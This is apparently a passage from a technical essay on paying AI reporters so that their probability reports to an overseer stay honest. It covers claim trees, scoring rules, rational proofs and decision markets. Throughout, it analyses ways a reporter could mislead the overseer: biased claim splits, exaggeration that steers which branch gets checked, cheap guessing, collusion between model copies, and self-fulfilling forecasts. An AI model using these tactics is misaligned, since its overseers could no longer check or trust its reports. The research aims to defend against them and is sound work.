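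Claims about mathematics and code raise a deeper problem, because their truth is already fixed. In the obfuscated argument about x, each of the ten subclaims is that a particular interval contains no factor of x, and Bob gives each one a probability of 0.9. But arithmetic determines which interval contains the factor, so only one pattern of truth values is logically possible, and the only strictly coherent reports are 0 for the false subclaim and 1 for the other nine. These reports dominate Bob's, with a total Brier penalty of 0 compared with 0.9 for his, but he would have to factor x to find them. The same is true of A in the payroll example once the code and the set of valid inputs are settled.

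A bounded reasoner needs a weaker standard. One option is to count as possible every world that the reasoner can't rule out with the computation it has. Bob then has ten worlds, one for each interval that might hold the factor, and his reports of 0.9 are coherent. Logical induction, a method from 2016, instead weakens the betting test. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them so that no bettor with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Its probabilities become fully coherent only in the limit, so the reports an overseer receives on a particular day may still be incoherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes bounded Dutch books as a training objective for language models.

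### How the split changes the answer

A coherent reporter gives a claim the same probability however someone divides it into subclaims, but people don't. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed experienced mechanics a fault tree, a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. Its seven main branches included the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and the last was "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw the tree with three branches missing. The cases from those branches should all have moved to "all other problems", but the estimate for that branch rose by only half as much as it should have. People who were not mechanics did much worse.

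*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations and identified the main one as availability, meaning that people underrate causes that don't readily come to mind. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew the subject well were less biased by missing branches but still didn't fully adjust for them. These comparisons show that people's estimates depend on which causes are listed, but not which list brings the estimates closer to the real frequency of car faults.

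Tversky and Koehler turned such findings into a theory in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Unpacking a hypothesis into its parts raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. The probabilities people give to two exhaustive possibilities add up to about 1, but those for three or more add up to more than 1. *Medicine in words and numbers* found this in diagnosis. Participants read three cases and judged either two named diagnoses and "other", or a longer list that broke "other" into several options. The probabilities added up to more than 1 in all three cases, and the total was higher with the longer list.

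Several rival accounts need no special rule for descriptions. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes such biases to noise in otherwise sound probabilistic reasoning. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which builds on *The Bayesian Sampler*, has a formula for the size of the effect. Imagine a person who recalls N cases and counts how many fit the event, then hedges toward one half by adding α invented cases that fit and α that don't. On average, an event with probability P gets the estimate

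(NP + α) / (N + 2α).

The hedge enters once if a person judges the whole event but M times if they judge M exclusive parts, so their estimates for the parts add up to (M − 1)α / (N + 2α) more than their estimate for the whole. For example, suppose N = 10, α = 1, and the real probability that a release fails is 0.4. An honest person who judges failure as a whole puts it at about 0.42. An equally honest person who judges four exclusive kinds of failure, each with probability 0.1, gives about 0.17 to each and 0.67 in total.

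The AI that splits a claim may also benefit from the verdict, so it can exploit these effects. To block the release, it can list many specific ways for the payroll run to fail. To get the release approved, it can list a few and leave the rest under "any other problem", which the reader will probably underrate. The number of subclaims also matters under "all true". If ten independent subclaims each have probability 0.99, the probability that all are true is 0.90. The person in the example would give that conjunction 0.84 if asked about it directly, but would give each subclaim about 0.91 if asked about them one by one. An overseer who multiplied those ten numbers would get 0.38.

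Unpacking a claim into subclaims sometimes lowers its judged probability, so the overseer can't rely on a standard discount for fine splits. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) reports a 2004 experiment in which Sloman and colleagues split "death from disease" into pneumonia, an unlikely cause, and other diseases. The split lowered the judged probability, contrary to support theory.

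It is safer to ask for the probability of the whole claim before showing its split into subclaims, let an opposing AI propose a different split, and compare the answers. A large difference shows that the wording is affecting the judgement, but not which answer is better.

AI reporters may have biases of their own. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two AI systems separately about each of three labels, exactly one of which applied. One system's probabilities summed to 1.14 on average and the other's to 0.71. Spelling out "not this label" as "one of the other two" did not raise the probability that either system gave, although support theory predicts that it would for people. A splitter would first have to learn how a particular system errs in order to exploit it.

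## Paying for a whole tree of reports

Once a reporter has given probabilities for A and B, coherence limits what it can report for C, but does not determine which probabilities the overseer should ask for. The simplest extension of the single-claim payment is to check both payroll subclaims and pay the sum of the Brier scores for A and B. Each report affects only its own score, so the reporter's unique best reports are still 0.8 and 0.7.

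This sum does not determine P(C). Another reporter could give C a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.6 and still honestly report the same two marginals and receive the same payment in every possible world. An overseer who releases software only when P(C) is above 0.65 should treat these two reporters differently but can't tell them apart.

### Marginals, conditionals or the whole table

The overseer could also ask for P(C) and score it. With two subclaims, the three probabilities determine the entire joint table. But the overseer can establish that C is true only by checking every subclaim, which it will almost never do in a tree with a million leaves. If it scored C only when it had found a false subclaim, the reporter would do best to report 0 for C.

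A chain of conditional probabilities avoids this. The reporter states 0.8 for A, then 0.75 for B given that A is true, and the overseer multiplies the two to get 0.6. The checks can follow the same order and stop at the first false subclaim.

Chains also fix the problem with Bob's reports on the number x. His ten marginals of 0.9 didn't show that the ten subclaims can't all be true. In a chain, his honest reports are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and so on, down to 1/2 for the ninth subclaim and 0 for the tenth. The tenth is 0 because if the first nine intervals contain no factor, the last one must. The product is therefore 0, which is Bob's actual probability that x is prime.

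The number of reports the overseer needs depends on the aggregator. Under "all true", it needs one probability for each subclaim, conditional on all the earlier ones being true. Under "most true", it also needs probabilities for later subclaims when an earlier one is false. It can ask for each subclaim's probability given how many of the earlier ones are true, then compute the distribution of the number of true subclaims one subclaim at a time. An aggregator that treats every pattern of truth values differently may require the full joint distribution.

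| What the reporter states | Numbers for q subclaims | For q = 10 | Aggregators it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals | q | 10 | Only bounds on P(C) |
| Each subclaim, given that all earlier ones are true | q | 10 | "All true" |
| Each subclaim, given how many earlier ones are true | q(q + 1)/2 | 55 | Any that depends only on the number true |
| The full joint distribution | 2^q | 1,024 | All |

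At twenty subclaims the joint table has over a million entries. (The estimator in prover-estimator debate also has to deal with a joint distribution, as the section on that protocol explains.)

### The log score adds up along a chain

Under the log score, paying for a chain of conditionals is the same as paying for the joint distribution. Suppose the reporter gives A a probability of 0.8, and B a probability of 0.75 if A is true. If both turn out true, the reporter earns ln 0.8 + ln 0.75 = ln 0.6, or about −0.511, which is the log score for giving "A and B" a probability of 0.6. If A is true and B is false, it earns ln 0.8 + ln 0.25 = ln 0.2. The same holds in the two cases where A is false, if the reporter also states B's probability given that A is false. This works for any number of subclaims because logarithms turn products into sums.

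The Brier score has no such identity. When both subclaims are true, the penalties for the chain that starts with A total 0.2² + 0.25² = 0.1025. In the other order, the same beliefs are 0.7 for B and 0.857 for A given B, and the penalties total 0.110. Applying squared error to the four-cell table gives 0.22. Each payment rewards honesty, but the amounts differ, so whoever chooses the order or the split also influences the payment. Under the log score, the payment is ln 0.6 in every order.

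The log score is also easy to compute, since the overseer looks up only the probability of the world that occurred. A Brier score for the joint table requires the sum of the squares of all 2^q entries. Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, cite an older theorem that, with three or more outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper score that depends on a single entry. They also prove that any proper score computed from at most a quarter of the entries has unbounded payments.

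They avoided this by having the overseer draw a world at random from the reporter's distribution. The sum of squares in the Brier score equals the average reported probability of a world drawn this way. The overseer can therefore pay twice the reported probability of the actual world, minus the reported probability of the drawn one. This payment lies between −1 and 2 and has the same expected value as the Brier score for the whole table, but the overseer needs to look up only two probabilities to compute it.

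The reporter never has to write out the table, because its answers along a chain of conditionals supply both the look-ups and the random draw. A chain also guarantees that the probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1. Without that guarantee, a reporter could claim probability 1 for whichever world the overseer asked about and collect 2 − 1 = 1 every time, while an honest reporter of the payroll table expects only 0.42. A drawback of the bounded payment is that it can become too small to discourage dishonesty. If there are twenty independent subclaims, each as likely to be true as false, every world has a probability of about one in a million. An honest reporter then earns only about a millionth on average and has very little to lose by changing the report.

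### Markets in combinations of claims

Combinatorial prediction markets already collect joint distributions from people. In an ordinary prediction market, traders bet on whether a claim is true, and the price serves as a probability. A combinatorial market also accepts bets on combinations of claims, such as "A and B", and on one claim given that another is true.

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) turned the log score into such a market. The market displays a current joint distribution, which anyone may replace. A trader who does so eventually receives the score of the new distribution minus the score of the one it replaced. The intermediate scores cancel when the overseer adds up these payments, so the total cost depends only on the first and last distributions, not on how many people traded.

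Suppose the market displays the payroll table, and a trader who has studied the library raises the probability of B given A from 0.75 to 0.9. If A is false, the trader neither gains nor loses. If A and B are both true, the trader gains ln(0.9/0.75) = 0.18, and if only A is true, the trader loses ln(0.25/0.1) = 0.92. P(C) rises from 0.6 to 0.72, but P(A) stays at 0.8 and the probability of B if A is false stays at 0.5. Hanson proved that, with three or more possible worlds, only the log score always leaves the probability of the condition unchanged. Someone who knows about libraries can therefore correct the probability of B given A without changing someone else's estimate of A.

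Adding combinations doesn't raise the maximum expected subsidy. That maximum depends on the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, and the joint entropy is never greater than the sum of the entropies of the separate claims. If ten claims start at even odds, the maximum is 10 ln 2, or about 6.9 units, whether the market covers only the ten claims or all 1,024 combinations. But Hanson notes that updating the prices can be NP-complete in the worst case. A market that approximates them may miscalculate its probabilities and become what Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls a money pump, which traders can exploit much as de Finetti's opponent exploits incoherent prices.

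Working markets have kept the computation manageable by using a Bayes net, a graph that records which claims depend directly on which others. If each of 100 claims depends directly on at most three others, the net needs at most 800 numbers instead of 2^100. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes DAGGRE, a market on foreign events that handled about 100 claims at a time from 2011 to 2013, and plans for a successor with about 1,000. An overseer could use a Bayes net for a claim tree, but someone would have to identify the links between branches, and an unnoticed link is what makes an incoherent tree look coherent.

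### Incentives fade with depth

A conditional report earns a score only if its condition comes true. Suppose the reporter gives the condition a probability of w, and believes that the subclaim has probability p if the condition holds. Its expected payment for reporting r is w times the ordinary expected score, so it still does best by honestly reporting r = p. But the expected loss from misreporting is also multiplied by w, which makes it w(p − r)² under the Brier score.

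If the path continues with probability one half at each level, the overseer reaches a node ten levels down with probability 1/1,024. Exaggerating by 0.1 lowers the reporter's expected payment by 0.01 at the top of the tree, but by only about 0.00001 at this node. If the reporter also earned a bonus of 0.001 × r whether or not the overseer reached the node, its best report would be p + 0.0005 at the top and p + 0.512 ten levels down, capped at 1.

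Asking for the joint distribution doesn't solve this. The log score adds up along the chain, so a dishonest joint report lowers the expected score by the sum of the expected losses at each node, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that node. A lie about an unlikely branch therefore lowers the expected score very little, however the overseer collects the reports.

The overseer could multiply the payment at each node by one over the probability of reaching it, which here means paying up to 1,024 on the rare paths that get that far. If the overseer has a fixed maximum payment, it must instead scale down the scores near the top. The overseer also needs to know the probability of reaching the node, and it can't safely take this from the reporter. If it divided the score for B given A by the reported probability of A, the reporter could state a tiny probability for A and collect a huge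 payment whenever A turned out true.

Random checks weaken the incentive in the same way, and they deter a single well-placed lie much less than widespread exaggeration. Suppose the overseer checks 100 of a million leaves, chosen at random after the reports are in, so each leaf has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked. A reporter that overstates every leaf by 0.1 has an expected loss of 100 × 0.01 = 1. A reporter that knows one leaf is false and reports 1 for it has an expected loss of only 0.0001, and under "all true" that one lie may be enough to reverse the verdict.

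These calculations assume that the reports don't influence which branch the overseer checks. "Conditional forecasts when reports decide which branch is checked" drops that assumption.

### Rational proofs

Azar and Micali showed how much an overseer could learn from a reporter that responds to even the smallest incentive. In a classical interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions an untrusted prover and then accepts or rejects its claim. In a rational proof, the verifier instead pays the prover, which wants only to maximize its expected payment.

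Their main example is counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula, meaning the combinations of true and false for its variables that make the formula true. A formula with 20 variables has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible assignments. The prover states how many satisfy the formula. The verifier then tosses 20 coins to pick one assignment and evaluates the formula on it. The verifier divides the prover's count by 2^20, treats the result as the reported probability that a random assignment satisfies the formula, and pays the prover a Brier score. The actual probability is the true count divided by 2^20, so the prover does best by stating the true count, even though the verifier evaluates the formula only once and never confirms the count.

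The same method works for every problem in #P, the class of such counting problems. A classical proof consisting of one message can't even establish whether more than half of the assignments satisfy a formula, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The advantage disappears if the verifier can ask questions over a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Rational and classical proofs then both cover exactly PSPACE, the class that Irving and colleagues obtained for debate.

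Subclaim A in the payroll example fits this scheme. Suppose the new function takes 20-bit inputs, so A is true if the function returns the right value on all 1,048,576 of them, but it fails on exactly one. A prover that reports no failures is wrong about A, but the fraction it reports is off by only 2^−20. Under the Brier score, the expected loss from this error is the square of that, about 9 × 10^−13.

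The individual payments are even less encouraging, because the false report earns slightly more than the true one whenever the test picks an input that works. The true report earns more only when the test picks the single failing input, and then by about 0.000002. An AI in training would see that case about once in a million tests.

Any other cost or motive will outweigh an incentive this small. The reward gap is the smallest expected loss for a prover that always answers wrongly. Campanelli and Gennaro (2017), in *Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations*, explain that the verifier can make honest work worthwhile by multiplying the payment by the cost of that work divided by the gap. If checking all the inputs costs the prover one cent and producing a false report costs nothing, the maximum payment would have to be about 11 billion dollars. *Efficient Rational Proofs with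 Strong Utility Gap Guarantees* (2018) also objects that an honest prover may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one, and designs protocols for provers that ignore small losses.

Azar and Micali also assume that the prover has unlimited computing power and so always knows the answer. A reporter with limited computing power could test 1,000 random inputs and report the fraction that worked. This would take about a thousandth of the work, and the reporter's expected loss would be at most 0.00025. The report may be honest, but if only one input fails, the sample will probably miss it.

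Later work therefore limits the prover's computing power and requires a gap that shrinks no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Counting the ones in a list of 1,000 bits meets this requirement, with a gap of about one in a million. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula doesn't, because the number of possible assignments doubles with each new variable. *Rational Sumchecks* (Guo, Hubacek and colleagues, 2015) calls these protocols rational arguments. Their 2014 paper covered problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, with a verifier that reads only a small part of the input, and the 2015 paper extended this to every problem solvable in polynomial time. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro (2023) gave the first practical construction for the larger class.

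### Guessing across many subproblems

A claim tree may contain thousands of subproblems, and the reporter has to divide limited computation among them. Campanelli and Gennaro (2015) showed in *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* that a prover in this position can earn more by giving many quick wrong answers than by solving one problem correctly.

In the counting proof, for example, if the true fraction is p, the honest count earns 1 − p + p² on average, which is never more than 1. Answering "one half" earns 0.75 for any formula. In the time it takes to count the satisfying assignments of one formula, a prover could answer "one half" for 1,000 formulas and collect 750. Multiplying every payment by the same number doesn't help, because the guesser's income rises by the same factor.

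In AI training, rewards can be negative, so an overseer could subtract 0.75 from each reward. Guessing "one half" would then earn nothing. But if 90 percent of the assignments satisfy the formula, the honest count now earns 0.16, and an estimate from 100 random assignments earns about 0.159. The estimate gets over 99 percent of the reward for about 0.01 percent of the work. That may be good enough for an overseer who needs only a rough fraction, but not for one who needs to know whether every input works.

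To restore composition, the payment must satisfy a stronger condition: a prover that does only a fraction of the honest work on a problem must earn, on average, no more than that fraction of the honest reward. Let R and E be the honest prover's expected reward and effort on one problem, and let R′ and E′ be those of any other strategy. The condition is

R′/R ≤ E′/E + ε,

where ε is a small allowance for lucky guesses. If every problem has the same R and E, a prover that spreads the effort E over k problems can earn at most R + kεR in total, so it gains almost nothing by cutting corners.

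The Brier score violates this condition because it pays well for answers that are nearly right. Campanelli and Gennaro's 2017 protocol uses all-or-nothing payments instead. The prover states the final result of a computation and the state of the computer halfway through. The verifier picks one of the two halves at random, asks for the state at its midpoint, and continues until a single step is left, which it checks itself. The prover gets the full payment if that step is correct and nothing otherwise. For a computation of 2^20 steps, this takes about twenty rounds and catches a false result with a probability of at least about one in a million. The protocol resembles recursive debate, except that each half is chosen at random rather than by an opponent who knows where the error is.

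Campanelli and Gennaro show that this protocol meets the condition, assuming that the prover cannot produce correct steps without computing them and that it does its work before it learns which steps will be checked. A prover that could delay its work might answer at random until the last round and then compute only the step that the verifier is about to check. To prevent this, the verifier can make the prover commit cryptographically to a record of all the steps in advance, in a way that lets the verifier open individual entries later.

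The assumption about guessing fits claim trees poorly because their leaves are yes-or-no claims. If 95 percent of the leaves are true, a reporter that answers "true" everywhere passes 95 percent of random checks without doing any work. The overseer could ask for supporting work that is hard to guess, such as the output of each test along with its verdict, but many leaf claims have no supporting work of this kind.

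The checks must also be unpredictable. In *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, Campanelli and Datta studied replacing the verifier's random choices with a public hash function, which lets the prover work out the checks itself. Two established rational protocols lost their guarantees with this change, even when the hash covered the whole input.

### When one answer determines another payment

In a claim tree, the reporter's answer to one question can also affect its score on another. Suppose the reporter has stated that a property holds for 70 percent of cases, and the overseer draws one case at random. The overseer can't settle even this case itself, so it asks the reporter and scores the answer by a separate rule. If the property doesn't hold in that case, the report of 0.7 should earn 0.51, but the reporter can raise this to 0.91 by lying about the case. If the lie lowers its score under the separate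 rule by only 0.01, the reporter gains 0.39 overall.

Campanelli and Gennaro shrink the payment for the outer claim so that it can't make up for the loss from lying about the inner one. They multiply it by the inner reward gap divided by twice the maximum outer payment. With an inner gap of 0.01 and a maximum outer payment of 1, the multiplier is 0.005, and the lie now gains 0.002 on the outer claim and loses 0.01 on the inner one. Azar and Micali use a similar discount when a prover answers several questions in a row, so that later rewards can't make up for the loss from a lie.

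The discount also shrinks the outer claim's gap. If that gap was also 0.01, the discount reduces it to 0.00005. A third layer built the same way has a gap of 2.5 × 10^−7, and by the sixth layer the gap is about 3 × 10^−14, smaller than the loss from miscounting by one in a million. Campanelli and Gennaro state their result only for a constant number of nested questions. An overseer who can settle the sampled case without asking the reporter doesn't need the discount.

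## Conditional forecasts when reports decide which branch is checked

So far the overseer has decided what to check without looking at the reports. An overseer with little time will want to look first, because the reports show which subclaims are doubtful. Suppose it inspects only the payroll subclaim with the lower reported probability, pays a Brier score for that report and pays nothing for the other. The reporter still believes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.7, and it reports 0.8 for A:

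| Report for B | Overseer inspects | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | B | 0.790 |
| 0.79 | B | 0.782 |
| 0.81 | A | 0.840 |
| 0.99 | A | 0.840 |

A small exaggeration lowers the expected score, as it should. But an exaggeration that takes the reported probability of B above 0.8 moves the inspection to A and raises the expected score. Because B is then not inspected, the reporter can give any probability above 0.8 for B without changing its score.

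Under the Brier score, an honest report scores worse on average the closer the claim's probability is to 0.5, so the reporter gains by steering the inspection toward claims it is sure about. If the tree also contained a subclaim with probability 0.99, such as "the code compiles", the reporter would do best to report 0.99 for that subclaim and 1 for both A and B. The overseer would then inspect the 0.99 subclaim, even though it least needed checking.

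### Forecasts that steer a decision

Economists met this problem in decision markets, which Hanson proposed in 1999. A decision market runs one prediction market for each option open to a decision maker, who takes the option with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can gain by misreporting. For example, a company will invest in either solar or wind power, and the market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader thinks the chance for solar is 1/3 and agrees with the market about wind. If the trader corrects only the solar estimate, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing for the correction. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to gain 1/9 under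 the Brier score for the correction. The company then has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

A lone forecaster has a similar motive. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 paper on decision rules. In the payroll software, suppose a bug has two candidate fixes. The forecaster believes the first has a 0.5 probability of working and the second 0.25, and the overseer applies whichever fix has the higher reported probability. If the forecaster reports honestly, the overseer applies the first fix and the average Brier score is 0.75 (higher is better). If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first fix and 0.25 for the second, the overseer applies the second and the average score rises to 0.8125. The overseer can test only the forecast for the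 fix it applies, and that forecast is accurate, so even a long record of such forecasts would look excellent.

Othman and Sandholm proved that the trouble does not come from the Brier score in particular. As Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, recounts, suppose the overseer always takes the option with the best forecast and uses a symmetric score, one that treats all outcomes alike and so doesn't favour "works" over "fails". No such score can guarantee that the overseer finds its best option and gets an honest forecast for it. (A forecaster may also care directly which option wins, a case that Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analyses and that "Reports that also win approval" takes up.)

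Honest forecasts for every option are even harder to get. If two traders in a decision market disagree only about an option that the overseer is certain not to take, any given report earns them both the same expected payment. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both. Chen and colleagues use this argument to show that a strictly proper decision market must give every option a positive chance of being chosen. With only one forecaster, the overseer can rule out an option after certain reports, but arbitrarily close to any such report there are others after which every option must have a positive chance. Chen and colleagues doubt that this exception has much practical use.

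Uncertainty about other people's reports can replace a random choice. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a mechanism in which people report simultaneously, without seeing the reports theirs will be judged against. Nobody can tell which option the combined reports will select, so each person has some chance of being scored on any option, even though the selection rule is deterministic. This would probably work less well for copies of the same AI model, which may be able to predict each other's reports.

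### Random checks and scaled payments

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, remove the motive to steer which branch is checked. The overseer selects a branch at random, giving every branch a positive chance, and divides the selected branch's score by its chance of selection, so unlikely selections lead to larger payments.

The proof takes a few lines. Let wᵢ be the chance that the overseer checks branch i, which may depend on the reports in any way. Let Eᵢ be the expected score of the report on branch i if the overseer checks it. The expected payment is

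w₁(E₁/w₁) + w₂(E₂/w₂) + … + wₙ(Eₙ/wₙ) = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ.

The chances cancel, so the reporter gains nothing by changing them. Each Eᵢ depends only on the report for branch i, and under a strictly proper score it is highest only when that report is honest.

Suppose the overseer checks the payroll subclaim with the lower report nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. Honest reports earn 0.84 + 0.79 = 1.63 on average. If the reporter raises B to 0.81, the overseer still usually checks A, but the expected payment now falls by 0.0121. The warning in "Paying for a whole tree of reports" about dividing by a probability that the reporter supplies does not apply here. The reporter can influence the chance that a subclaim is checked but cannot misstate it, because the overseer sets that chance and makes the draw.

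Chen and colleagues compare the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly if the assistant might mark any question and gives proportionally more weight to questions that are less likely to be marked. The overseer can read the reports before setting each branch's chance of being checked, as long as the reporter trusts that no chance will be zero. But the overseer must know the chances it used, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether unbiased estimates could replace them. The overseer can know the chances exactly if a program picks the branch using random numbers, but not if a person inspects whatever looks suspicious.

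The largest possible scaled payment grows without limit as a branch's chance of selection approaches zero. At a 1 percent chance, the payment is 100 times the ordinary score. A cap on payments therefore sets a minimum chance for every branch. If the ordinary score is at most 1 and the overseer can pay at most 20, each branch needs a chance of at least 5 percent. With ten branches, these minimums add up to 50 percent, so the overseer can select its preferred branch at most 55 percent of the time. With a million leaves and a single check, the overseer would need to be able to pay a million.

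Large, rare payments are also a noisy signal to train on. Suppose an honest reporter gives B a probability of 0.7 and the overseer checks B one time in a hundred. Exaggerating by 0.1 would lower the reporter's expected payment by 0.01, but the standard error of the average payment falls to 0.01 only after about 650,000 reports. Subtracting 0.79 from every score before scaling it cuts that number to about 34,000 without changing the incentives. Hudson makes the general point that arbitrarily small chances require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

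The other drawback is that the overseer must sometimes act against its own estimate. A manager who uses such a market to choose between two software developers has to risk hiring the slower one, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior". This matters less when the overseer is choosing which claim to inspect, because the choice doesn't affect whether A or B is true, and a random inspection takes only the inspector's time. If the overseer is choosing which fix to apply, the random draw can select one that breaks the payroll. Scaled payments are therefore much better suited to checking a claim tree than to making decisions.

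### Designs that avoid a random decision

Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result covers only symmetric scores, so an overseer that is willing to say which outcome it wants can avoid it by using an asymmetric one. If the forecaster reports a probability r that the chosen fix will work, the overseer can pay 2r − r² if the fix works and −r² if it fails. The forecaster then does best by honestly reporting its probability p, which earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the forecaster also prefers the fix with the 0.5 chance, which earns 0.25, to the one with the 0.25 chance, which earns 0.0625.

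*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that every payment that works this way amounts to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the overseer's project. In the example, the forecaster pays r² for 2r shares, each worth 1 if the fix works. The price of each additional share rises from 0 to 1, so the forecaster stops buying when the price reaches p.

A claim tree can use the same payment with "false" as the desired outcome. The reporter expects a payment of 0.09 if the overseer inspects B and 0.04 if it inspects A, so it directs the overseer to B and honestly reports 0.7 for B. It has no particular reason to be honest about A, as long as its report for A stays above 0.7. A reporter that also built the tree could profit by adding false subclaims, so another party would have to split the claims. Prover-estimator debate works this way, and the party that splits the claims also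 chooses the branch.

Paying the forecaster a share of the overseer's payoff elicits only the best option and its expected value to the overseer. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any payment that strictly rewards honesty about anything else, such as the probability of a particular outcome, can give the forecaster a reason to recommend a worse option. For example, suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes and a bad action has one certain outcome. A Brier-type score over the outcomes pays an honest forecaster 0.1 on average for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

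Boeken and colleagues add an exception. If the overseer knows that the expected values of any two options differ by more than some amount Δ, it can add an ordinary proper score multiplied by Δ, which is too small to change the recommendation. The penalty for misreporting is also small. With Δ at 0.05, exaggerating a probability by 0.1 carries an expected penalty of 0.0005 under the Brier score.

Hudson objects to shares because the overseer must write down what it values, which is difficult in general, and because some outcomes could change its values or its ability to report them honestly. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that with several experts, the overseer must also stop them from short-selling, since an expert that has bet against the project profits when it goes badly.

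The overseer can also break the link between the decision and the score by scoring forecasts of something it will observe whatever it decides. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) assumes that the overseer has its own clue, such as the result of a quick test of one of the options, and scores forecasters on how well they predict it. An overseer that lacks such a clue can get one from an adviser who receives a share of the profit, or from two peers who earn more when their clues agree. In simulations with two options and clues that pointed to the truth two-thirds of the time, trained agents performed about as well as a Bayesian calculation that used everyone's clues.

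The design assumes that the clues are independent apart from what they reveal about the options, and that forecasters don't collude with whoever supplies the clue. A weak clue also reduces the incentive to report honestly. If the clue is right two times in three, a reporter that believes B with probability 0.7 should predict a favourable clue with probability 0.57. Exaggerating B by 0.1 changes that prediction by only 0.033, so the expected penalty is a ninth of what it would be if the overseer checked B itself.

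Wang and Pfeiffer had earlier turned the scaled payments into tradable securities, in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021). When the overseer has a 1 percent chance of checking B, a security on B pays 100 if the overseer checks B and finds it true, and nothing otherwise. A trader who believes B with probability 0.7 values the security at 0.70. If it costs 0.60, the trader expects to gain 0.10 and can't lose more than 0.60. Under the equivalent score, a trader who made the forecast worse might owe the overseer a large multiple of the ordinary loss. Expected payments are the same in both designs, and the overseer still has to choose at random what to check. Securities therefore help human traders, who have to cover their losses, more than an AI whose training reward can be negative.

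If the overseer can observe the chosen option many times, it can remove the reward for predictability directly. Boeken and colleagues estimate how far the forecast is from the truth instead of how well it predicted each result. For a forecast f and n yes-or-no results, of which a fraction m are "yes", the penalty is

(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in m, so the expected penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. An honest forecaster therefore expects a penalty of zero however predictable the option is, and gains nothing by steering the overseer's choice. However, a forecaster faces no penalty for lying about an option that the overseer doesn't take. The method also needs at least two results for each option observed, and a leaf claim usually has only one truth value to find. An overseer could apply the method to groups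 of similar leaves.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's proposal uses at least two forecasters and rewards each with its own score minus the average score of the others. If the overseer moves to an option that is easier to predict, everyone's score rises, and the subtraction cancels the rise. The overseer uses the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the option with the best one.

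Suppose both forecasters report 0.2 for the first fix and 0.25 for the second. The overseer applies the second fix and both forecasters earn zero. Either could gain 0.09 from the other by reporting the true 0.5 for the first fix, which the overseer would then apply. If both instead report 0.9 for the second fix, one of them can switch to the true 0.25 and gain 0.42, and the overseer will still apply that fix because of the other's report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the overseer takes its best option and all the forecasters are honest about it. Any symmetric design with these properties must be zero-sum.

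The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities and profit from each other's lies whenever they can. Two copies of one model that always make the same false report earn zero, the same as an honest pair, so we can't tell the pairs apart by their payments until one copy deviates.

Forecasts for options the overseer doesn't take are only loosely constrained. If one of them is wrong enough, a rival can report a more favorable forecast for that option, get the overseer to take it and gain from the error. Hudson also considers an overseer that always takes an option the forecasters disagree about, if there is one. This makes honesty strictly best for every option, but even slight noise in the reports would then make the decision arbitrary. This drawback is smaller in a claim tree, where the overseer would only be inspecting a subclaim that two reporters disagree about. The proof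 would still require both reporters to know the same probabilities.

In Hudson's experiments, small neural networks forecast the results of eight options, and training took account of how each forecast changed which option was chosen. Under an ordinary score, accuracy averaged over the options rose and then dropped sharply, and the overseer's results levelled off. Under the zero-sum score, accuracy and the overseer's results both kept improving. Training with the zero-sum score also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. This score rewarded forecasters for the size of their lead, whereas those in "Contests between forecasters" compete for a prize.

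### Reports that change the outcome

In the examples above, a report changes which fix the overseer tries but not how likely either fix is to work. A report that changes the probability of the event it forecasts is called a performative prediction. One example is the low report for B that led the engineers to replace the library.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count such a prediction as honest if it matches the forecaster's belief about the event once the prediction is public. Such a report is called a fixed point. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a run on a bank, and readers withdraw money if the forecast worries them. They give a formula for the readers' response under which 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. Under the Brier score, the AI does best by reporting that a run is certain,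 which makes the actual probability about 0.95 and earns an average score of about 0.95. The honest report of 0.1 would have earned 0.91 and made a run much less likely.

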